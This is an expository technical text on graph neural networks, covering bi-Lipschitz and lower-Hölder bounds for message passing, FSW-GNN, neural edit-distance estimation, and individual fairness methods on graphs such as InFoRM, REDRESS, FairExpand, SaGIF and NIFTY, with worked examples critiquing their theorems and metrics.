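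Upper Lipschitz constants multiply from layer to layer, but a network can lack a lower bound in expectation even when each of its layers has one. Davidson and Dym originally claimed that a network built from lower-Hölder parts is itself lower-Hölder in expectation, but withdrew the claim after other researchers found an error in the proof. The counterexample is a pair of graphs that a two-layer network can separate only if its first layer distinguishes {−ε, ε} from {0, 0} and also {1 − ε, 1 + ε} from {1, 1}. One threshold can't be close to both 0 and 1, so a network with a single threshold per layer can't separate the graphs, whatever its weights. Davidson and Dym suspect that sufficiently wide ReLU networks have a finite lower-Hölder exponent, but have not proved it.

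### Hard trees and ordinary benchmarks

The exponents describe networks with random weights, and training could in principle find better weights. Davidson and Dym conjecture that poor separation at the start is hard for training to overcome. They tested this by training two-layer networks to tell the two kinds of tree apart, using 100 pairs with ε between 0.1 and 1. Their two sum networks, one with ReLU and one with smooth functions, reached an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. So did GIN, a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network. The sorting network reached 1.0, as did a ReLU network that adapts its thresholds to the range of the neighbours' features. Widening the representations to as many as 512 numbers didn't help the networks that scored 0.5.

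This is strong evidence that separation in theory can be worthless in practice, since GIN can in principle separate every pair of graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test separates. But Davidson and Dym designed the trees so that networks that use sums would fail on them, and ordinary data are less demanding. On MUTAG the sorting network reached 91.0% and GIN 89.4%, with standard deviations of about 6 percentage points. On NCI1 they reached 83.6% and 82.7%. In predicting structural properties of peptides, a graph convolutional network did slightly better than the sorting network when both had the full budget of 500,000 parameters, but worse when both were much smaller. Davidson and Dym attribute this to the sorting network's lower bound, which holds in expectation even for a width of 1.

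A practical drawback of the sorting network is that its designer must know the size of the largest neighbourhood in advance, because the network pads every neighbourhood to the same size.

### Building FSW-GNN

Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues (2024), in *FSW-GNN*, remove the need for padding and prove a bi-Lipschitz bound for a fixed network instead of an average over random ones. The initials stand for Fourier sliced-Wasserstein, the name of its aggregation method, which works as follows:

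1. Project each neighbour's vector onto a direction, which gives one number per neighbour, and sort the numbers.
2. Turn the sorted list into a step function Q(t) on the interval from 0 to 1. With n neighbours, each number fills a step of width 1/n.
3. Choose a frequency ξ and compute z = 2(1 + ξ) · ∫ Q(t)·cos(2πξt) dt over the interval.
4. Repeat with other directions and frequencies, and append the number of neighbours to the list of results.

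The output has the same length for any number of neighbours. The last step must include the count because duplicating every neighbour leaves Q unchanged.

For the neighbours −ε and ε, Q is −ε on the first half of the interval and ε on the second. Frequency 0 gives twice the mean, which is 0 for both collections in Davidson and Dym's example, {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε}. Frequency 1/2 gives −6ε/π for the first collection and −12ε/π for the second. The difference is about 1.9ε, so it shrinks only as fast as the input distance.

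Each layer of FSW-GNN appends this result to the node's own vector and applies a learned function. The readout aggregates all the node vectors in the same way.

### Why the lower bound holds

Sverdlov and colleagues prove their theorem for the tree mover's distance and the doubly stochastic distance. Two graphs with adjacency matrices A and B are isomorphic if AP = PB for some permutation matrix P, which renumbers the nodes. The doubly stochastic distance relaxes this condition. It is the smallest possible size of AS − SB over all matrices S with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The full version adds terms for features and for different numbers of nodes, and is zero exactly when the Weisfeiler–Leman test can't separate the graphs.

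The theorem covers graphs with at most N nodes and features from a closed and bounded set. It requires a network with N layers, linear update functions and vectors of at least 2Nd + 2 numbers, where d is the number of input features. Such a network is bi-Lipschitz in the doubly stochastic distance for almost every choice of weights. It is also bi-Lipschitz in the tree mover's distance if the set of features excludes the zero vector, which would look like padding. A similar bound holds for the vectors of single nodes under the tree distance.

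The proof fixes the edges of two graphs and lets only the features vary. With distances measured by sums of absolute values, the input and output distances are both piecewise linear functions of the features. They are zero for exactly the same features, because the network separates everything the test separates. On each piece, the ratio of the two distances stays between limits set by their values at the corners. A bounded domain has finitely many pieces, and graphs with at most N nodes have finitely many edge patterns, so one pair of constants works for all of them.

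Smooth sums and ReLU sums fail at different steps of this proof. Smooth sums aren't piecewise linear. Near zero they behave like x², which has the same zero as x but becomes arbitrarily small relative to x. ReLU sums are piecewise linear, but they are zero for too many pairs. Sorting has neither problem, and Sverdlov and colleagues note that their proof also shows that the sorting network is bi-Lipschitz.

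The formula requires very long vectors for large graphs. The citation network Cora has 2,708 nodes with 1,433 features each, so its vectors would need about 7.8 million numbers, whereas the experiments on Cora used 128. Sverdlov and colleagues argue that far fewer numbers than the formula requires are enough when the data vary in only a few independent ways.

### Measured distortion and distant nodes

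Sverdlov and colleagues compared pairs of four-node rings. In one ring, all nodes had the same feature vector. In the other, they added a small vector to the features of two opposite nodes and subtracted it from those of the other two, so the total stayed the same. They estimated distortion by dividing the largest observed ratio of output distance to input distance by the smallest. FSW-GNN had considerably lower distortion than its competitors under both graph distances. Because the estimate comes from a sample, it may again be too low, and these pairs target a known weakness of sums.

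Lower bounds also matter when information has to travel far. In deep networks, all node vectors can become nearly equal (oversmoothing), or a change at one node can have almost no effect on distant nodes (oversquashing). Sverdlov and colleagues tested long-range transfer by placing one of five labels at a node and having the network predict it at another node r steps away. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. Only FSW-GNN reached 100% for every r from 2 to 15 on all three graph shapes they tried. In another task, which requires matching a node with the right neighbour, FSW-GNN was perfect up to radius 8, the largest tested. The sorting network failed at radius 8, and the other networks failed from radius 6.

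Results on ordinary data were mixed. FSW-GNN outperformed the sorting network, a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network on six of nine node classification datasets. On Wisconsin, a graph of only 251 web pages, it reached 81.6%, compared with 73.9% for the sorting network and 49.4% for graph attention. On two denser graphs the sorting network did much better, scoring 78.1% to FSW-GNN's 51.2% on one of them. In predicting peptide function, FSW-GNN scored 0.686, the same as a graph convolutional network.

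In the 2026 thesis, Sverdlov notes that the theorem proves finite constants exist but doesn't estimate them or show how they depend on depth, width or graph size. If distortion grows quickly with depth, a bi-Lipschitz bound offers little protection over long distances, and accuracy on the label task does fall beyond a radius of about 20. FSW aggregation also differs from a sum in several ways, so the experiments don't show that the lower bound caused the improvement. Sverdlov proposes comparing aggregation methods that have equal capacity but different distortions. Speed is a smaller concern, since a test run on MUTAG took 0.11 seconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for standard networks.

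### Estimating edit distance

If a network preserves distances between graphs, the distance between two representations could be used in place of a graph distance that is hard to compute. Shivottam and Mishra (2026) apply this idea to edit distance in *Towards Metric-Faithful Neural Graph Matching*. Many estimators encode each graph with a graph neural network and then predict the edit distance from the representations. Shivottam and Mishra replaced the encoder with FSW-GNN in eight such estimators and changed as little else as possible.

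Their theory assumes a fixed, finite collection of graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test can tell apart. For different graphs in the collection, the ratio of edit distance to doubly stochastic distance then lies between two positive numbers a and b. If the encoder has constants c and C, it follows that

(a/C) · (distance between representations) ≤ edit distance ≤ (b/c) · (distance between representations).

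The encoder also ranks two pairs of graphs correctly whenever their edit distances differ by a factor of more than (b/a)·(C/c). With b/a = 3 and a distortion C/c of 2, this factor is 6. A pair at edit distance 13 would certainly rank above a pair at distance 2, but a pair at distance 10 might not.

Without this assumption, b can't be finite, because the two triangles and the ring have edit distance 4 and doubly stochastic distance 0. The assumption also makes any encoder that separates all the graphs in the collection bi-Lipschitz, including encoders based on sums, because a finite set of positive ratios has a smallest and a largest member. The theory therefore favours FSW-GNN only if its distortion is smaller on the data in question, which has to be measured.

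The new encoder reduced the average error of all eight estimators on all four main datasets and improved their rankings of pairs. The table shows the mean absolute error for four estimators on AIDS (a set of molecules) and IMDB-16 (a set of social networks).

| Estimator | AIDS, original | AIDS, FSW-GNN | IMDB-16, original | IMDB-16, FSW-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraSP | 0.061 | 0.028 | 1.205 | 0.114 |
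| SimGNN | 0.691 | 0.298 | 0.912 | 0.296 |
| GraphEDX | 0.572 | 0.537 | 3.180 | 2.842 |
| GEDGNN | 1.782 | 1.421 | 0.348 | 0.221 |

GraSP and SimGNN, which predict from one vector per graph, gained more than GraphEDX and GEDGNN, which match individual nodes. Replacing GraSP's encoder when neither encoder was trained reduced the error by 25.6% to 90.5% across six datasets, so at least part of the advantage comes from the architecture and not from easier training.

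Certifying that a pair satisfies the Lipschitz condition under edit distance requires a guaranteed lower bound on the distance, which these estimates don't yet provide. The left side of the inequality would give one, but finding the constant a requires the edit distances themselves, and a graph outside the collection may have a different ratio. The experiments also left out edge labels and unequal edit costs.

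### Which differences should remain

The fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues has no lower bound, so it never requires a lender to treat two different people differently. A lower bound would be a separate requirement, and whether it helps depends on the distance used.

Suppose two applicants are alike in everything relevant to a loan but differ in gender, and gender is one of the node features. Their task distance is zero, so a fair network must give them the same representation. A network that is lower-Lipschitz in the tree distance cannot do this, because their tree distance is positive. As with walk distances, deleting gender from the features may not be enough, because a network that preserves small differences between neighbourhoods may preserve the ones that reveal gender.

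The final loan decision can still be fair, because the lower bound applies only to the representation. A later step can discard information that should not affect the decision, for example by ignoring the part of the representation that depends on gender. But someone has to design or train that step, because a bi-Lipschitz encoder does not provide it.

A network can also do harm by losing differences between graphs. Suppose one bank account receives two payments of 5,000 and another receives payments of 100 and 9,900. If only the second pattern indicates money laundering and the network gives both accounts the same representation, investigators must either flag both, which harms an innocent customer, or flag neither, which misses the crime. Both policies satisfy the condition of Dwork and colleagues, because identical treatment never violates it. The harm appears only as a loss of accuracy,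 and no later step can repair it, because the representation no longer contains the information that distinguishes the accounts.

A lower bound is therefore easiest to justify when it uses the same task distance as the fairness condition:

c · d(x, y) ≤ D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K · d(x, y).

Irrelevant differences then disappear, because d is zero for them, and relevant ones remain. Sverdlov's thesis similarly describes designing representations as choosing which distinctions to remove and which to keep, although its examples are renumbered nodes and rotated objects rather than people. FSW-GNN meets such a condition for distances that follow from message passing, but these may not match the task distance for a decision such as whether to approve a loan.

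## Similar nodes within one graph

When the people being compared are all nodes of one graph, such as the applicants in a lender's social network, a table with one similarity for each pair can replace a fairness distance formula that covers every possible person. Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, built the first framework for individual fairness on graphs around such a table.

### A limit for each pair, and a limit for the total

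The table is a similarity matrix S. Its entry S(i,j) is a non-negative number that is larger for more similar people. The algorithm gives person i an output Y(i), which can be a single score or a vector. Kang and colleagues first require, for every pair,

‖Y(i) − Y(j)‖² ≤ ε / S(i,j),

where ε is a chosen tolerance. With ε = 0.01, two people with similarity 1 can have scores at most 0.1 apart, and two people with similarity 0.25 can have scores at most 0.2 apart. If the similarity is 0, there is no limit.

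Because this may be too strict to achieve for every pair, they multiply both sides by S(i,j) and add up the results:

Σ S(i,j) · ‖Y(i) − Y(j)‖² ≤ m·ε

Here i and j each run over all n people, and m is the number of nonzero entries in S. The left side equals 2·Tr(YᵀLY), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. L is the graph Laplacian of S, the diagonal matrix of S's row totals minus S. Kang and colleagues call Tr(YᵀLY) the bias.

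The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts each pair twice, as (i,j) and (j,i), while the trace counts it once. Suppose three people have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The first two have similarity 0.8, the last two have similarity 0.5, and the first and third have similarity 0. The bias is 0.8·0.2² + 0.5·0.5² = 0.157, and the double sum is 0.314. *SaGIF* keeps the factor, but *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) sets the trace equal to the double sum, so bias figures from different papers can differ by a factor of 2.

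### Is 1/S a distance?

Kang and colleagues interpret the limit for each pair as a Lipschitz condition with constant ε. The input distance is 1/S(i,j) and the output distance is the squared Euclidean distance. Neither is a metric. The squared Euclidean distance, for example, violates the triangle inequality, because it is 1 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 2, but 4 from 0 to 2.

Dwork and colleagues made the triangle inequality optional but required the distance from a person to themselves to be zero. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, the distance 1/S is at least 1 even for two identical applicants, so their scores can be up to √ε apart. As with edit distance under unit costs, any model with scores between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition for ε = 1.

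The function 1/S can also violate the triangle inequality. A common choice for S is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two people's feature vectors. Suppose the first and third vectors are at right angles and the second lies halfway between them. The second person's similarity to each of the others is 0.71, so 1/S is 1.41, while the first and third have similarity 0, so 1/S is infinite. The condition therefore sets no direct limit on the difference between the first and third people's scores. But with ε = 0.01, each of their scores can differ from the second person's by at most 0.12, so they can differ from each other by at most 0.24. Using the angle as the distance would avoid both problems, because it is zero for identical vectors and obeys the triangle inequality.

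### What the total hides

InFoRM's total depends on the average pair, unlike a Lipschitz constant, which depends on the worst one. Suppose 100 pairs of people have similarity 1, all other pairs have similarity 0, and ε is 0.01. In 99 of the 100 pairs, both people get the same score, but in the last pair one person gets 0.90 and the other 0.19, a squared gap of about 0.5. The average squared gap across the 100 pairs is then about 0.005, so the results pass the test even though the last pair's squared gap is about 50 times its own limit.

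The test becomes even looser if S also includes each person's similarity of 1 to themselves. This adds 200 nonzero entries to m, one for each person, which doubles the permitted total but adds nothing to the actual total.

A low bias does limit the gap in every pair, because all the terms are non-negative and so no squared gap can exceed the bias divided by that pair's similarity. In the example, however, the permitted bias is 100·0.01 = 1, which would allow a pair to have scores of 0 and 1. Reporting the largest term alongside the total would show the badly treated pair with almost no extra work.

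### Changing the graph, the algorithm or the result

InFoRM offers three ways to reduce the bias. One changes the input graph, by searching for edge weights that stay close to the original ones but give less biased results. Another changes the algorithm, by adding α times the bias to the quantity it minimises. For PageRank and a suitably normalised S, this amounts to running PageRank on a mixture of the original graph and the similarity graph.

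The simplest way is to adjust the finished results Ȳ by solving

(I + α·L)·Y* = Ȳ.

If two people with similarity 1 have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, setting α = 1 moves the scores to 0.7 and 0.5. Their average stays at 0.6, and a larger α brings them closer together. The method needs only the results and S, so someone without access to the algorithm can still use it.

Kang and colleagues tested PageRank on five networks with two similarity matrices, one based on cosine similarity and the other on the Jaccard index. The Jaccard index of two nodes is the number of neighbours they share, divided by the number of nodes adjacent to at least one of them. The table shows the range over all ten combinations of network and matrix.

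| What changes | Reduction in bias | Share of the original top 50 nodes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Input graph | 2–69% | 68–100% |
| Algorithm | 48–74% | 82–94% |
| Result | 27–49% | 78–98% |

Changing the graph took more than 10,000 times as long as adjusting the result. Each method minimises the same bias shown in the table, so some reduction is expected. The small change at the top of the ranking is more informative.

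The trade-off was sometimes worse with LINE, an algorithm that computes a vector for each node. On a biological network with cosine similarity, adjusting the result removed 97% of the bias but lowered link prediction quality from 0.682 to 0.634, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Changing the algorithm raised the quality to 0.740 but removed only 8% of the bias.

Kang and colleagues also bound how far an adjustment can move the results:

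‖Y* − Ȳ‖ ≤ 2α√n · (‖S − A‖ + √r·σ) · ‖Ȳ‖

Here A is the adjacency matrix, r is its rank and σ is its largest singular value. They argue that the bound is fairly small in practice, because many real graphs have low rank and normalising A keeps σ at or below 1. But for 10,000 nodes, r = 100, σ = 1 and α = 0.5, the right side is 1,000·‖Ȳ‖ even if S equals A. The adjustment cannot move the results by more than ‖Ȳ‖, because the eigenvalues of (I + αL)⁻¹ lie between 0 and 1. In this example, the bound is therefore informative only for α below 0.0005.

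A low bias describes only the current results on the current graph, so it does not guarantee robustness. One new edge can change the results and any similarities that depend on the edges. One chapter of *Algorithmic Foundation of Fair Graph Mining* (Kang, 2023), a dissertation that includes InFoRM, develops attacks that alter a graph to make a model less fair. Individual fairness in graph neural networks is one of the targets.

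### Comparing rankings instead of distances

InFoRM was designed for algorithms such as PageRank, although later researchers have used its bias measure as a penalty when training graph neural networks. In *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Dong, Kang and colleagues proposed an alternative, REDRESS. They argue that a Lipschitz constant is hard to choose because input and output distances use different scales, and that the same distance can mean different things for different people.

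In this example, two pairs of people each have a limit of 25 on the distance between their outputs. The first pair's outputs are 30 apart and violate the limit, although no one else's output is closer to that of the pair's first person. The second pair's outputs are 20 apart and satisfy the limit, although almost everyone else's output is much closer to that of the pair's first person.

REDRESS therefore compares rankings. For each node i, it ranks all other nodes once by their similarity to i according to S and once by the similarity of their outputs to i's output. Dong and colleagues call the predictions individually fair if the two rankings agree for every node.

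Sorting provides no useful gradient for training, so REDRESS works with pairs of nodes. For two nodes j and k, it converts the difference between their output similarities to i into a probability that j is more similar to i than k is. It then penalises the network if this probability disagrees with S, giving more weight to mistakes that have a larger effect on the top of the ranking. For a graph of 16,484 nodes, this would take about two trillion comparisons. Comparing only the ten nodes whose outputs are closest to i's reduces this to about 740,000.

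The usual measure of success is NDCG@k, which is also used to evaluate later methods such as JacoLip. For each node i, it takes the k nodes whose outputs are most similar to i's and adds up their similarities to i in S, with less weight for lower positions. It then divides this total by the highest total any ranking could reach, and averages the result over all nodes.

Suppose k = 2, and the two people most similar to i have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. A standard choice of weights is 1 for the first position and 0.63 for the second. The best possible total is 0.9 + 0.63·0.5 = 1.215. Swapping the two people gives 0.5 + 0.63·0.9 = 1.067, and dividing this by the best total gives a score of 0.88. If two people with similarity 0.1 take their places, the score is 0.13.

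Dong and colleagues tested two network architectures on each of six graphs, once with feature similarity and once with structural similarity. REDRESS improved NDCG@10 in all 24 cases, by 3.5% to 67.5% relative to the ordinary network. Prediction quality changed by −4.5% to +2.9%. Adding InFoRM's penalty instead often lowered the ranking score, which is unsurprising because InFoRM doesn't optimise rankings.

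A correct ranking doesn't guarantee similar treatment, however. If an applicant's score is 0.9 and the three most similar applicants have scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order, the ranking is perfect, but the applicant's score differs from the closest match's by 0.6. Conversely, if all scores lie between 0.500 and 0.501, everyone gets nearly the same treatment, but the ranking can be entirely wrong. Ranking fairness removes the need to choose a Lipschitz constant, but without one it doesn't limit how much the scores of similar applicants can differ.

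### Who decides which people are similar

Both frameworks take the similarity matrix S as given. Kang and colleagues accept any such matrix but acknowledge that choosing one may require expert knowledge of legal, ethical or social concerns. Dong and colleagues also expect people to determine S for each problem. But both groups computed S with standard formulas in their experiments.

The main objection is that choosing S already requires the moral judgement that a fairness test is supposed to provide. Rating two applicants as similar means deciding that their remaining differences shouldn't affect the outcome. When S is computed with a formula such as cosine similarity, nobody defends that decision, and every feature is treated as relevant.

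Features can also reflect past discrimination. If an employer underpaid women for years and past salary is a feature, a woman will look similar to men who did less demanding work, and individual fairness will then require the model to treat her like them. Connections can have the same problem. Kang gives the example of college recruitment, where information about opportunities reaches students from high-income families more than it reaches others. A similarity measure based on who knows whom would rate the two groups as different. Kang adds that aggregation over neighbours can amplify such bias, so correcting the features alone may not be enough.

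An alternative to defining similarity with a formula is to ask people to compare individuals. People can judge whether two applicants deserve equal treatment more easily than they can assign a number to their similarity. PFR, a method for data without edges, builds a graph from such judgements and learns features that place linked people close together. But 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs, and experts can judge only a few of them. The judgements can also be biased, although people can examine and dispute them one by one.

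### Extending a few known pairs

FairExpand is designed to extend a small set of known similarities between nodes to a whole graph. It trains a graph convolutional network with InFoRM's penalty on the known pairs. It then trains a second network to predict which other pairs are similar, adds some of those to the set, and repeats the process. Salganik and colleagues gave it 20 to 50 pairs per graph to start with.

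A standard predictor mostly proposes new pairs among people who already appear in a known pair. FairExpand therefore takes eight new pairs from the predictor in each of 15 rounds and picks two more at random.

The table shows results for four of the six graphs. The first number is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, and the second is the bias on test nodes.

| Graph | Ordinary network | InFoRM penalty | FairExpand |
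|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 / 32,624 | 0.88 / 8,021 | 0.78 / 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 62,277 | 0.85 / 8,982 | 0.81 / 5,712 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 360 | 0.85 / 239 | 0.85 / 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 / 111 | 0.75 / 126 | 0.76 / 77 |

Salganik and colleagues combine the two numbers into a balance score, with a 70% weight on the accuracy a method preserves and 30% on the bias it removes. They report the highest balance for FairExpand on five of the six graphs. But applying their formula to the averages in the table puts the simpler InFoRM penalty slightly ahead on Coauthor (0.90 to 0.87), Amazon (0.90 to 0.88) and Cora (0.79 to 0.77). Averaging over separate runs can change these scores slightly, so FairExpand's advantage is uncertain on these three graphs, though it is clearer on Citeseer.

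The random pairs are hard to defend as fairness constraints, because nobody has judged these people to be similar. On Coauthor, adding random pairs lowered the bias from 5,141 to 2,780 and the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.78. Penalising differences between the outputs of arbitrary nodes pulls all outputs together, which tends to lower the bias for any S. In an extreme case, PFR had a bias of 0.00 on Cora but an F1 score of only 0.37, which suggests that it gave nearly every node the same output.

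The experiments also used no human judgements. Salganik and colleagues computed cosine similarities between features, kept the pairs above a threshold and randomly chose the "known" pairs from these. They then measured bias with the same formula. In a stricter test, they used half of the features to define similarity and the other half to train the network. FairExpand had lower bias than the InFoRM penalty on all six graphs, but a lower F1 score on most of them. So FairExpand can extend a regular pattern from very few examples, but expert judgements may not follow one.

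### Similarity of connections

Another reply is that features are the wrong basis for similarity, or at least an incomplete one. In *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information*, Sium, Li and Varshney (2024) argue that a graph neural network can favour people because of their position in the network. For example, one of two equally qualified candidates might get a job because of shared acquaintances, and a paper with many early citations tends to attract more citations than an equally good paper with few.

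The SFIF method computes two descriptions of each node's position before training. The first is a version of PageRank in which every node passes a fixed share of its score to low-ranked nodes. The second comes from a singular value decomposition of the adjacency matrix, which summarises the large-scale pattern of connections. SFIF uses these descriptions to calculate similarities between all nodes, then feeds the similarities to a second network, which it trains alongside the ordinary one.

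On ACM, a citation network, SFIF raised NDCG@10 for structural similarity from 24.5 to 69.2 and accuracy from 71.3% to 77.5%. The feature similarity score hardly changed, from 45.2 to 45.4. The decomposition alone gave a structural score of 70.2, so the fairer version of PageRank may have contributed little on this graph.

A large structural gain is unsurprising, since SFIF gives the network structural similarities as input. The gain also doesn't address the example of the two job candidates. Sium and colleagues measure structural similarity by the Jaccard index, so two equally qualified candidates with no contacts in common have similarity 0, and treating them alike never improves the structural score. The score improves when people who share contacts get similar outputs, but an advantage that comes from contacts may be what fairness should remove. Walk and tree distances avoid this problem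 because they can be small for two people with no contacts in common.

### When features and connections disagree

*SaGIF* measures how often the two kinds of similarity agree. For each node, it lists the ten most similar nodes by features and the ten most similar by connections. The node's similarity consistency is the share of nodes that appear in both lists, so three shared nodes give a consistency of 0.3.

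In ACM and two co-author networks, most nodes had low consistency. Nodes with higher consistency also had higher NDCG@10, whether S came from features or from connections. *SaGIF* attributes this to message passing, which makes neighbours' representations more alike. If the nodes with the most similar features are far apart in the graph, their outputs can become less similar. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and nodes with high consistency may differ from the others in other ways.

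*SaGIF* combines both kinds of similarity. Its main version links each node to the nodes with the most similar features, and averages the resulting graph with the original one. Two nodes count as similar if they have similar connections in this combined graph. A separate encoder turns the similarities into extra inputs for the network at every layer, so the network can use them without changing its main representations.

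The results depend on the architecture. With SGC, a simplified graph convolutional network, the method raised NDCG@10 on ACM from 57.2 to 63.1, while REDRESS reached 59.7. With an ordinary graph convolutional network on the physics co-author graph, it scored 32.3, just below the unmodified model's 32.5 and well below REDRESS's 37.4. Averaged over six graphs, the method ranked first on NDCG@10 for both architectures.

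These scores use only feature similarity so that they can be compared with earlier work, although *SaGIF* argues that feature similarity alone misidentifies similar people. The experiments therefore don't test whether the combined measure identifies them better. The combined measure also gives features and connections equal weight, and a lender would have to justify that weighting morally, just as it would have to justify using either measure alone.

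### One network, several fairness scores

The choice of S can change a network's score even if the network stays the same. For each graph, the table gives two NDCG@10 scores that Dong and colleagues report for the same predictions by an ordinary graph convolutional network.

| Graph | Feature similarity | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | 47.3 | 25.4 |
| Co-authors in physics | 34.8 | 1.6 |
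| BlogCatalog | 16.7 | 32.5 |
| Flickr | 13.1 | 22.4 |

The physics network looks about twice as fair as the BlogCatalog network when similarity is based on features, but far less fair when it is based on structure. Some of this difference may come from how the score is calculated. In a sparse graph, most pairs of nodes share no neighbours and have a Jaccard index of 0, so a node that is only slightly out of place can add nothing to the score.

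Comparing methods on the same graph avoids that problem, but their ranking can still reverse with the kind of similarity used. In experiments by Sium and colleagues on the ACM graph, REDRESS beat SFIF 48.9 to 45.4 on feature similarity but lost 32.0 to 69.2 on structural similarity. Results also depend on the type of measure. When Salganik and colleagues trained REDRESS with only a few known pairs on Flickr, bias as measured by InFoRM rose to about 170 times that of the ordinary network. They also cite a 2024 analysis by He, Kang and others of how sensitive such fairness measures are.

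### Fairness between groups

Individual fairness can conflict with statistical parity, which requires a model to accept the same share of each demographic group. Suppose a lender considers two groups of 100 applicants, and income is the only relevant difference between people. In group A, 80 applicants have a high income, and in group B, 40 do. Strict individual fairness gives everyone with a high income the same chance h of a loan, and everyone with a low income the same chance l. The expected acceptance rates are

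0.8h + 0.2l for group A and 0.4h + 0.6l for group B.

They differ by 0.4·(h − l), so they are equal only if h = l. The lender can satisfy both conditions only by ignoring income. Otherwise, parity requires treating some people with the same income differently because of their group. Whether that is unfair depends on S. If group B has lower incomes because of past discrimination, income arguably isn't a fair measure of similarity between the groups.

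*GUIDE* (Song, Dong and colleagues, 2022) addresses another inequality between groups, in which a model treats similar people consistently in one group and inconsistently in another. InFoRM's total can hide this. If 900 similar pairs in group A have an average squared gap of 0.01 and 100 similar pairs in group B have an average of 0.05, the overall average is only 0.014. GUIDE trains attention weights to reduce both the difference between the groups and the overall bias.

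Equal consistency doesn't imply equal acceptance rates. If the lender accepts everyone with a high income and no one else, people with the same income always get the same result. Both groups then have an average gap of 0, even though their acceptance rates are 80% and 40%.

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) expresses both types of unfairness in the same mathematical form, so the same correction can reduce either. Each unfairness score is the absolute value of a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities. For parity, the sum is the difference between the groups' average probabilities. For individual fairness, it adds up each person's probability minus the average for the k most similar people.

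In this form, however, violations of individual fairness can cancel out. If k = 1 and two people with probabilities of 1 and 0 are each other's closest match, they contribute +1 and −1, so their total is zero even though the difference in treatment is as large as possible. InFoRM squares the gaps, so they can't cancel.

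## Training for fairness by limiting sensitivity

NIFTY, JacoLip and SFG can train a network without the table of similar people that InFoRM and REDRESS need. All three limit how strongly the network responds to changes in its input. The NIFTY and JacoLip papers argue that this limit makes a network fairer, while SFG uses it to keep a separate fairness method stable.

### NIFTY: altered copies of the same person

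*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) connects stability with counterfactual fairness. A network is stable if its node representations satisfy the Lipschitz condition when features or edges change. It is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as gender, doesn't change the representation. Both requirements compare a person with an altered copy of that person, so one training method can be used for both.

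During training, NIFTY creates altered copies of the graph. It adds random noise to some features, deletes a few edges at random and flips the sensitive attribute between 0 and 1. It then minimises

(1 − λ) · (classification loss) + λ · (disagreement between original and copy).

Agarwal and colleagues set λ to 0.6 throughout. They measure disagreement by the cosine distance between a node's two vectors, after an extra layer has transformed one of them to match the other. Low disagreement doesn't imply a low Lipschitz constant, because cosine distance ignores length. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have cosine distance 0 but are 9 apart in Euclidean distance.

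NIFTY also changes the network's layers, which have the form

h_new(u) = σ(W_a·h(u) + W_n·(sum of h(v) over the neighbours v of u)).

It divides W_a, the matrix for the node's own vector, by its spectral norm, so that W_a has norm 1. It doesn't normalise W_n, the matrix for the neighbours.

### A missing term in the stability theorem

For a network with K layers, the stability theorem states that

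‖change in u's representation‖ ≤ ‖W_a‖₁ · ‖W_a‖₂ ··· ‖W_a‖_K · ‖change in b‖.

Here the subscript on each norm is the layer number, so ‖W_a‖₁ is the norm of W_a in the first layer. The vector b lists u's features and has a 1 for each node adjacent to u. After normalisation the product of the norms is 1, so the representation should never change by more than b does.

The proof leaves out the sum over neighbours because NIFTY deletes each edge with only a small probability. That makes a large change unlikely, but a Lipschitz bound must hold for unlikely changes too. For example, if both weights are 1 and u has a neighbour with feature 1,000, deleting the edge between them changes b by 1 and u's vector by 1,000.

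The theorem can fail even if no edge changes. Suppose u is the hub of a star with 100 leaves, all features are non-negative, and both weights are again 1. If u's feature rises by 1, the first layer raises the hub and every leaf by 1. The second layer adds the hub's increase to those of all 100 leaves, so the hub's value rises by 101, but the theorem allows a rise of only 1. A valid bound must include the neighbours. Adding the constants of the two terms does this, and for this star it gives a bound of (1 + 10)² = 121.

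A second theorem applies the same inequality to flipping the sensitive attribute, which changes b by 1. The flip should therefore change the representation by at most the product of the norms, which is again 1. The proof has the same gap, but even a correct proof wouldn't establish counterfactual fairness, which requires a change of 0. For example, a one-layer network that outputs only the sensitive attribute satisfies the bound.

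Agarwal and colleagues also prove that if flipping the attribute leaves a representation unchanged, any classifier that uses only the representation gives the same prediction. But training only makes the two representations similar, so a person close to the decision boundary can still get a different prediction after the flip.

### NIFTY on the credit and bail graphs

Agarwal and colleagues built three graphs for their tests. The first connects 1,000 clients of a German bank who have similar accounts, and the task is to identify good credit risks, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The second connects 18,876 defendants released on bail in the United States, and the task is to predict whether a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, with race as the sensitive attribute. The third connects 30,000 credit card holders with similar spending and payment patterns, and the task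 is to predict default, with age as the sensitive attribute.

The table shows a graph convolutional network before and after adding NIFTY. Unfairness here is the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes when the sensitive attribute flips, and instability is the percentage whose label changes when random noise is added to the features. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points. AUROC measures predictive quality as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

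| Graph | AUROC | Unfairness | Instability | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 74.0 → 70.3 | 21.4 → 1.1 | 11.8 → 4.5 | 41.9 → 15.1 |
| Bail | 86.5 → 81.4 | 9.0 → 0.8 | 22.0 → 13.3 | 8.5 → 3.2 |
| Credit default | 73.0 → 71.9 | 2.0 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 1.0 | 10.8 → 12.4 |

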